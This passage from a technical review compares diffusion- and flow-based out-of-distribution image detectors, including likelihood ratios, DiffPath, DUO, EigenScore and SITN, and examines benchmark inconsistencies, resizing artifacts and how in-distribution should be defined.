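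*Unsupervised Novelty Detection in Pretrained Representation Space with Locally Adapted Likelihood Ratio* (Ahmadian, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested such a ratio on images. It used vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet without labels, and the in-distribution data was also unlabeled. The tasks were near-OOD, such as detecting new bird species after seeing about half the species in a dataset.

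The in-distribution model finds the training image $\hat z$ nearest to the test image in feature space and fits a Gaussian around it, using the ten nearest neighbours of $\hat z$ to estimate how much each feature varies locally. Suppose these neighbours typically differ from $\hat z$ by 1 in one feature and by 0.1 in another. A test image that differs by 1 only in the first feature is ordinary, while one that differs by 1 only in the second is ten standard deviations away, even though plain nearest-neighbour distance treats the two alike.

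The background model is a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, and the score is

$$s(z) = \log p_{\text{background}}(z) - \log p_{\text{local}}(z)$$

with a high value marking an image as OOD. Like Ren and colleagues, the team assumes that some features describe irrelevant matters, such as the scenery behind a bird, and that both models fit them equally well. The background model is crude on purpose. It also gives new species a somewhat lower likelihood, which works against detection, so the method depends on this drop being smaller than the local model's.

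| AUROC | Birds | Flowers | Food | Lymph node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gaussian with ratio | 0.713 | 0.918 | 0.664 | 0.802 |
| Locally scaled distance, no ratio | 0.698 | 0.901 | 0.665 | 0.749 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.660 | 0.803 | 0.633 | 0.622 |

These results are for an encoder pretrained with DINO. The middle row is a different method that makes a similar local adjustment but has no background model. Judging by its scores, most of the gain on birds and flowers comes from the local scaling, and dividing by the background model adds only 0.015 to 0.017. The difference is larger, at 0.053, on tissue scans, where the detector has to find signs of cancer. When the team removed the background model from their own method, the average AUROC never improved, and on the tissue scans it fell well short of the full method's. They suspect that the signs of metastasis are subtle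 and mixed in with many irrelevant features, which is the situation the ratio is meant for.

The team chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on the test data, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. The ratio's advantage shrank when they fine-tuned the encoder on the in-distribution images. On one split of each dataset, its average lead over nearest-neighbour distance fell from 0.107 to 0.027, and on the food dataset that distance overtook the ratio (0.805 against 0.772).

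Ahmadian and colleagues also tried a background Gaussian fitted to the features of ImageNet as a whole, which is the feature-space counterpart of Schirrmeister and colleagues' general model. It did about as well overall when the encoder had not been fine-tuned. Both backgrounds are single Gaussians, and none of *Revisiting Likelihood-Based OOD Detection by Modeling Representations*, Järve and colleagues, or Bhuyan divided a diffusion density by a second one. That experiment would take little compute by current standards. Järve and colleagues trained each of their CIFAR models in a little over three hours on one graphics card, and the ImageNet-200 model in about 19 hours, so the main decision is which images to train the background model on.

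## Do detectors without the ratio do better, and are the comparisons fair?

Since 2024, several groups have built OOD detectors from diffusion and flow-matching models without using a likelihood ratio. Most of these detectors measure the path from image to noise, the network's response to small changes in its input, or the noise at the end of the path, and don't compute a likelihood. Their reported AUROCs are often higher than those of the 2019 corrections, but the AUROCs two papers report for the same detector on the same pair of datasets can differ by as much as 0.65.

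### The shape of the path to noise

DiffPath, which Heng, Thiery and Soh proposed in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, uses one diffusion model for every task, even if that model never trained on the in-distribution data. It follows the probability-flow equation from the image to noise in ten steps and records the network's noise prediction $\varepsilon_\theta$ at each step. The size of the prediction measures how fast the image moves along the path, and the change in the prediction, $\partial_t\varepsilon_\theta$, measures how much the path bends. DiffPath summarises both with six numbers:

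$$\sum_t \langle \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rangle_p \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_t \langle \partial_t\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rangle_p \quad\text{for } p = 1, 2, 3, \qquad \langle v\rangle_p = \sum_i v_i^{\,p}$$

The method computes six path statistics for each image in an in-distribution set, fits a mixture of Gaussians to the results, and flags any image whose statistics have a low density under the mixture. This is close to Morningstar and colleagues' density of states method, but with path statistics in place of likelihoods.

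The odd powers preserve information about sign. For the vector (2, −1), the sums of the first, second and third powers are 1, 5 and 7. For its negative they are −1, 5 and −7, so the two can't be distinguished by the sum of squares alone. A simpler version of DiffPath, which uses only the overall size of $\partial_t\varepsilon_\theta$, had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 for CIFAR-10 against its own photographic negatives, while the six-number version had 0.994.

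Heng and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two distributions equals an integral of the squared differences between their noise predictions. Computing this integral requires a model of each distribution, but DiffPath has only one, so the theorem motivates the method but does not apply to it. They justify using a single model by observing that one trained on ImageNet also maps images of house numbers and faces approximately to Gaussian noise. Training matters, since a network with random weights scored 0.501 on average.

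*Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) tested DiffPath on scientific data, with diffusion models trained from scratch, and reported AUROCs of 0.929 to 0.993 for the six-number version. But it argues that ordinary flow-matching models send OOD inputs along straight, efficient paths that look the same as those of valid data. If so, DiffPath would not carry over to flow matching.

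In 2025, Abdi and colleagues published a successor, DiffPathV2, for zero-shot detection with generative foundation models. When Javid and colleagues ran both versions on the same face-trained model, DiffPathV2 had the higher average AUROC (0.810 against 0.784), but the gain was uneven across dataset pairs. With faces as the OOD data, the AUROC rose from 0.328 to 0.883 when SVHN was in-distribution and fell from 0.887 to 0.513 when CIFAR-100 was.

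### The bias returns without a likelihood

The most obvious way to avoid likelihoods is to add noise to an image, let the model remove it, and measure how much the result differs from the original. A model should restore familiar images better than unfamiliar ones. Proposition 1 of Javid and colleagues, cited above to explain why diffusion likelihoods fail, concerns this reconstruction error.

The proof takes a few lines. With $D_p$ and $D_q$ again standing for the best denoisers for in-distribution and OOD images, the error on an OOD image $x$ with noisy version $x_t$ splits into two parts:

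$$x - D_p(x_t) = \big(x - D_q(x_t)\big) + \big(D_q(x_t) - D_p(x_t)\big)$$

Given $x_t$, the first part averages to zero, because $D_q$ predicts the average of all the clean OOD images that could have produced $x_t$. Squaring the sum and averaging therefore removes the cross term, leaving the difficulty of denoising OOD images plus the mismatch between the denoisers. OOD images that are easy enough to denoise can thus still get a lower error than in-distribution images.

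This argument doesn't use a density. The bias towards simple inputs arises because some inputs are easier to model, and squared reconstruction error measures that ease as directly as likelihood does. With models trained on CelebA, reconstruction error alone scored only 0.558 on house numbers, and Javid and colleagues had found it almost fully reversed for models trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The proposition assumes squared error, so it doesn't apply directly to DDPM-OOD, an earlier detector that compares images with a perceptual measure instead.

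### Curvature, covariance and sensitivity

Suppose familiar inputs take the values +1 and −1 and the unfamiliar input is 0. Heavy noise obscures which familiar value an input started from, so the denoiser predicts a value close to 0. Its squared error is about 1 for familiar inputs and about 0 for the unfamiliar one. But the prediction is most sensitive to small changes in the noisy input when that input is near 0, because those changes shift which of +1 and −1 is more likely. Javid and colleagues prove a general version of this for data on two parallel sheets with OOD data halfway between them. Heavy noise reverses the order of the reconstruction errors, while the denoiser's uncertainty still ranks the data correctly on average.

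One can measure this uncertainty because of an identity between the spread of possible clean images and the derivative of the best denoiser:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid x_t] = \frac{\beta_t^2}{\alpha_t}\,\frac{\partial D_p(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are the strengths of the image and the noise. *EigenScore* (2025), presented at ICLR 2026, uses the eigenvalues of this covariance. Its premise is that a model's denoising predictions vary more on OOD inputs, which inflates the leading eigenvalues.

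*SCOPED* (2025) combines the size of the score (the gradient of the log-density) and how quickly the score changes around the input into one statistic. For data from the model's own distribution, the average squared size of the score equals minus the average trace of its derivative, so an imbalance between the two is a sign of unfamiliar data. SCOPED chooses its noise levels using only in-distribution data and needs about a tenth as many network evaluations as competing diffusion detectors.

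DUO, Javid and colleagues' own method, measures sensitivity inside the network instead of at its output. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, forwards and backwards, records how an intermediate layer responds, and adds up the three largest eigenvalues of the responses. It then combines this with reconstruction error:

$$S(x) = \gamma\, z_R(x) + (1-\gamma)\, z_J(x)$$

Here $z_R$ is the reconstruction error and $z_J$ the sensitivity, both standardised on 500 in-distribution images. A high value marks an image as OOD. DUO chooses the layer and the weight $\gamma$ using rotated and flipped copies of in-distribution images in place of OOD data. Across the 12 dataset pairs in its main test, sensitivity alone averaged 0.856, reconstruction error alone 0.704, and the combination 0.897.

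An intermediate layer may work better than the output because later layers can cancel a useful response before it gets there. Some measurements support this. With house numbers as OOD data, sensitivity rose clearly at the best intermediate layers but barely changed or fell at the output. The output's sensitivity is tied to the covariance, so this result also raises a doubt about EigenScore's premise, at least at the one noise level shown. In the same comparison, EigenScore scored 0.810 on house numbers with CIFAR-10 as training data and 0.661 with CIFAR-100.

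### Testing the noise itself

Bomatter and colleagues use the other end of the path. A flow-matching model maps Gaussian noise to images, and running it backwards turns an image into a noise vector $z$. If the image is in-distribution and the model is perfect, the 3,072 entries of $z$ for a CIFAR-10 image are independent draws from a standard Gaussian. Their method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), tests a single image for this in two ways. An Anderson-Darling test compares the sorted entries with what a Gaussian would produce. A second test computes the power spectrum of $z$, which shows how strongly each spatial frequency is present, and divides its standard deviation by its mean:

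$$S_{CV} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{PSD}}}{\mu_{\text{PSD}}}, \qquad S_{\text{SITN}} = \max\big(\hat F_{AD}(S_{AD}),\ \hat F_{CV}(S_{CV})\big)$$

For pure Gaussian noise, $S_{CV}$ is about 1, and repeating patterns raise it. The functions $\hat F$ convert each statistic into the fraction of held-out in-distribution images with a lower value. An image at 0.40 on the first test and 0.99 on the second gets a score of 0.99.

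These tests use information that the density doesn't capture. A vector of 3,072 ones has the same length as a typical noise vector, so its density under the Gaussian is typical, but the Anderson-Darling test rejects it. Sorting the entries of a real noise vector from lowest to highest doesn't affect the Anderson-Darling result, but it completely changes the spectrum.

| In-distribution / OOD | Density of states method | SITN |
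|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.776 | 0.986 |

On damaged CIFAR-10 images, SITN averaged 0.85 across 19 kinds of damage, compared with 0.59 for plain likelihood. Its lowest score was 0.60, for altered contrast. It detected added Gaussian noise less well than likelihood did (0.91 compared with 1.00).

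SITN depends on the flow turning unfamiliar images into unusual-looking noise, which no theorem guarantees. Le Lan and Dinh's result applies here because a Gaussian can be rearranged without changing its distribution, so an anomaly may map to ordinary noise. DiffPath even relies on diffusion models mapping unfamiliar images approximately to noise. The two methods are compatible if that noise keeps enough structure for SITN to detect, and SITN's results suggest that it does with flow matching. Bomatter and colleagues also found familiar photographs whose plain backgrounds remained visible as patches in the noise. SITN flags these photographs too, so one kind of simple image still causes false alarms. The researchers suspect the network's architecture is the cause.

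### How strong is the control of false positives?

Bomatter and colleagues prove that a user can set SITN's false positive rate without OOD data. They split the held-out images in half, use one half to estimate $\hat F_{AD}$ and $\hat F_{CV}$, and use the other to set the threshold on the combined score. If the target rate is $a$ and there are $n$ held-out images, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true rate is at most

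$$a + \frac{4\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)} + \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 5,000 held-out images and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is about 0.146, so a target of 5% guarantees a rate below 20%. Reducing the second term to 0.01 would take about a million images. But the bound is loose, and the measured rate on CIFAR-10 test images was close to the target.

A simpler argument gives a tighter guarantee on average. If $m$ held-out scores and one new in-distribution score all come from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ ranks, apart from ties. Flagging it only when it ranks among the top $k$ gives a false positive rate of $k/(m+1)$. With 2,500 scores and $k = 125$, that is just under 5%. This works for any score, including a likelihood ratio, so controlling false positives is no reason to prefer SITN. The guarantee does not cover how many OOD images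 the detector catches, and it fails if the images in use drift from the held-out ones.

### The scores and what they cost

Javid and colleagues ran the largest comparison, using every ordered pair of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. The table introduces two detectors, LMD and GEPC. LMD masks part of an image and has the model repaint it, while GEPC checks how consistently the model treats transformed copies of an image. The compute figures are for one image at a time on an A100 graphics card.

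| Detector | 12-pair average | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | Network evaluations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.876 | 0.657 | 197 | 0.28 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.880 | 0.642 | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.817 | 0.618 | 0.462 | 350 | 3.62 |
| DiffPathV2 | 0.810 | 0.535 | 0.483 | – | – |
| DiffPath | 0.784 | 0.554 | 0.475 | 10 | 0.29 |
| GEPC | 0.784 | 0.582 | 0.427 | 16 | 0.15 |
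| LMD | 0.771 | 0.601 | 0.569 | 10,000 | 190.85 |
| SCOPED | 0.756 | 0.553 | 0.446 | – | – |

DUO is about as fast as DiffPath because its evaluations can run in parallel, while DiffPath's ten steps have to run one after another. But DUO needs about twenty times as much computation, which matters more than the delay on a busy server.

All of these detectors are weak when CIFAR-100 is in-distribution and CIFAR-10 is not. DUO has the best AUROC, at 0.657, and five of the eight detectors are below 0.5. A model trained on a hundred classes of photograph is likely to score photographs from ten more classes as normal. DUO also scored only 0.544 on faces when CIFAR-100 was the training data. In a smaller experiment on simulated robots, it barely distinguished the movements of a medium-quality controller from training data that mixed several levels of skill (AUROCs of 0.513 to 0.579), probably because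 the medium-quality movements resemble part of that mixture.

Javid and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a ratio between two trained generative models. Heng and colleagues include one, Ren and colleagues' ratio applied to Glow, with figures taken from Morningstar and colleagues. It averages only 0.524, in line with its other poor results on models that aren't autoregressive. Schirrmeister and colleagues' 2020 ratio, between a fine-tuned PixelCNN++ and a general one, is a stronger baseline. On the six pairs they tested among CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, it averages 0.837, compared with 0.891 for DUO, 0.828 for EigenScore, 0.805 for DDPM-OOD and 0.724 for DiffPath. The ratio is better than DUO at detecting SVHN when trained on CIFAR-100 (0.900 against 0.839) but far worse at detecting CIFAR-100 when trained on CIFAR-10 (0.635 against 0.876).

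This comparison is rough because the test images differ and the ratio's general model was trained on a million extra images from the collection that CIFAR came from. Still, a ratio from 2020 does about as well as most of the newer detectors on far-OOD pairs, and the clearest gain from EigenScore and DUO is on near-OOD images.

### The same detector, different numbers

Researchers usually run competing methods themselves, and two teams can get very different results for the same method. Heng et al. and Javid et al. both tested DDPM-OOD, LMD and DiffPath. The DiffPath figures below all come from models trained on CelebA.

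| Detector | In-distribution / OOD | Heng and colleagues | Javid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.390 | 0.944 |
| DDPM-OOD | CelebA / SVHN | 0.636 | 0.992 |
| LMD | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.992 | 0.821 |
| DiffPath | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.910 | 0.729 |
| DiffPath | SVHN / CelebA | 0.979 | 0.328 |

On the nine pairs that both teams tested, DiffPath averages 0.918 in tests by its developers, Heng and colleagues, and 0.813 in tests by Javid and colleagues. EigenScore averages 0.925 on those pairs, so most of its lead over DiffPath depends on who ran DiffPath. DUO averages 0.969 and stays ahead either way. There is no sign of bad faith. Javid and colleagues used official code where they could, and DDPM-OOD did much better in their tests than in Heng and colleagues'. EigenScore was probably run competently too, since its lead author, Shirin Shoushtari, is also an author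 of the DUO paper.

The results also depend on which detectors are compared. DUO's comparison leaves out MSMA, a detector from 2020 that measures the size of the score at several noise levels. In tests by Heng and colleagues, MSMA averaged 0.945, ahead of DiffPath's best average of 0.931, with the same ten evaluations.

Heng and colleagues also tested Serrà and colleagues' complexity correction on diffusion models. With CIFAR-10 as training data, the correction raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.091 to 0.921. With the datasets swapped, the AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.080. The average over all their pairs dropped from 0.689 to 0.451. These large changes make it more likely that something went wrong with the correction in DUO's comparison, where it changed almost nothing. They also fit the earlier evidence that subtracting a file size helps detect simple OOD images but makes complex ones harder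 to detect.

### Resizing can decide the result

DiffPath's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CelebA fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when the resizing changed, a problem Heng and colleagues found in their own tests. Their ImageNet model takes images of 64 × 64 pixels, so they had to enlarge the CIFAR-10 images and shrink the CelebA photographs. Only the CIFAR-10 images came out blurred, and DiffPath could separate the two sets by blur alone.

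To correct this, the team first shrank the faces to 32 × 32, then enlarged both sets together. With CelebA as in-distribution data, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 also fell, from 0.998 to 0.807. Results for SVHN against CIFAR-10 didn't change, because those images start at the same size. The average over all pairs fell from 0.942, which would have been among the best in the paper, to 0.850.

Bomatter and colleagues shrink the larger images in their own tests to avoid this problem, but that doesn't make two datasets fully comparable. CIFAR images were also shrunk from larger pictures, and different ways of shrinking leave different amounts of fine detail.

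Such a difference may explain DiffPath's TinyImageNet results in DUO's comparison. DiffPath detects the photographs almost perfectly there, with an AUROC of 0.993 against CIFAR-10 and 0.995 against CIFAR-100, although it is close to chance at telling the two CIFAR sets apart. Heng and colleagues reported an average of only 0.607 across CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data. Javid and colleagues say only that they resized images to 32 × 32 when necessary. If the shrunken photographs have a recognisable sharpness, DiffPath may be detecting that, and the TinyImageNet scores of other detectors, including DUO's 0.952 and 0.855, could also be inflated.

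### Tuning and the choice of datasets

Javid and colleagues tested a variant of DUO in which they chose the layer and noise levels using real OOD images, mostly from CelebA. The average AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.920, but the whole gain came from the three pairs in which CelebA was also the OOD test set. With CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data, for example, the AUROC rose from 0.544 to 0.769 on faces but fell from 0.839 to 0.817 on house numbers.

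DUO proper uses no OOD images to choose its settings, and changing most of them hardly affects its average. The DiffPath paper tests several sizes and shapes of Gaussian mixture but doesn't say which data were used to choose between them. Tuning also happens less visibly, because researchers in this field know that a CIFAR-10 model is expected to detect house numbers as OOD, and a method that fails this test is unlikely to be published.

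The averages depend heavily on the same few datasets. DUO's average lead over EigenScore is 0.059, and two thirds of it comes from the three pairs with SVHN as OOD data. Only two of the 12 pairs are near-OOD (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in both directions), and DUO's lead on those is 0.006, well within sampling error for 500 images from each dataset. *SCOPED* warns that the choice of dataset strongly affects how separable OOD data are.

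Most of the images are also tiny. On human faces at 256 × 256 pixels, with animal faces as OOD data, DUO scored 0.999, EigenScore 0.532 and DiffPath 0.593. When the training data was ImageNet at 64 × 64, EigenScore averaged 0.732 on house numbers and textures, compared with DUO's 0.882. DUO's advantage therefore holds at these sizes, but an average on 32 × 32 images is weak evidence of how the other detectors will do on larger ones.

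### What is in-distribution for a model trained on the web?

EigenScore, DUO and SITN use "in-distribution" to mean "like the model's training data". This definition works for a model trained on CIFAR-10, but it isn't useful for one trained on billions of web images, which probably include house numbers, faces and photographs of animals. If the model's owner doesn't publish a list of its training data, outsiders also can't check whether a test image is OOD in this sense.

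Controlling false positives then limits detection. Suppose a detector flags at most 1% of the training distribution, and house numbers make up 5% of it. Even if every flagged image is a house number, the detector catches at most 20% of house numbers. In general, if a kind of image makes up a fraction $w$ of the training distribution and the false positive rate is $a$, no detector can catch more than $a/w$ of that kind. This limit matters only for kinds common enough that $w > a$.

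DiffPath defines OOD differently, as anything unlike a set of reference images that the user supplies. With the same model, a photograph of a face can therefore be in-distribution for one user and OOD for another. A ratio between a fine-tuned model and the original model works similarly, with the fine-tuning data as the reference set.

The underlying model's training data still matter under this definition. With CIFAR-10 as the reference set, DiffPath detected faces with an AUROC of 0.897 when its model had trained on CelebA, but scored between 0.482 and 0.502 with models trained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 or SVHN. Training on the reference images was not enough, and only the model trained on CelebA could detect the faces. DiffPath also used a model trained on CelebA in DUO's comparison, so it had an advantage over the other methods whenever faces were the OOD data. A web-scale model might have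 trained on a wide enough range of images for this not to matter, but these experiments don't test that. Javid and colleagues list adapting DUO to large pretrained diffusion models as future work.

### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a more basic objection, mainly to the large family of detectors built on classifiers. Some of these detectors flag inputs about which the classifier is uncertain, and others flag inputs whose features are far from the training features. Neither property is the same as coming from a different distribution.

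A classifier trained on cats and dogs may be unsure about a blurry photograph of a cat, which is in-distribution, and completely confident that a wolf is a dog. A hairless cat belongs to a training class, but its features could lie far from those of most cats, while the wolf's lie close to those of huskies. If in-distribution and out-of-distribution images get the same score, no threshold can separate them. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that such errors are irreducible, and that larger models, more data, better uncertainty estimates and training on example outliers don't remove the mismatch between what these scores measure and whether an image is out-of-distribution. They add that generative models have fundamental limitations of their own.

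One can defend the likelihood ratio as the right quantity for detecting OOD inputs, but only when $q$ is the real OOD density. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD then rises with $q(x)/p(x)$ and depends on the input only through that ratio. If a compressor or a pretrained model replaces $q$, the ratio indicates whether the input is more likely to come from that substitute, which is also not quite what the user wants to know.

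A more practical reply is that the answer to a different question can still be useful if it usually agrees with the answer to the original one. In Järve and colleagues' tests, nearest-neighbour distance in a classifier's features had an AUROC of 0.906 on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, higher than DUO's 0.876 on CIFAR-100 alone, although the distance benefited from class labels. The objection implies that such a detector must make some mistakes, but not that it makes more than the alternatives.

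Users also may not always want to know which distribution an input came from. A hospital, for example, wants to know when a diagnosis is likely to be wrong. It would want a detector to flag a blurry but familiar scan, but not a scan from a new machine that the classifier reads well. The benchmarks discussed here would count the first flag as an error and the second as correct.
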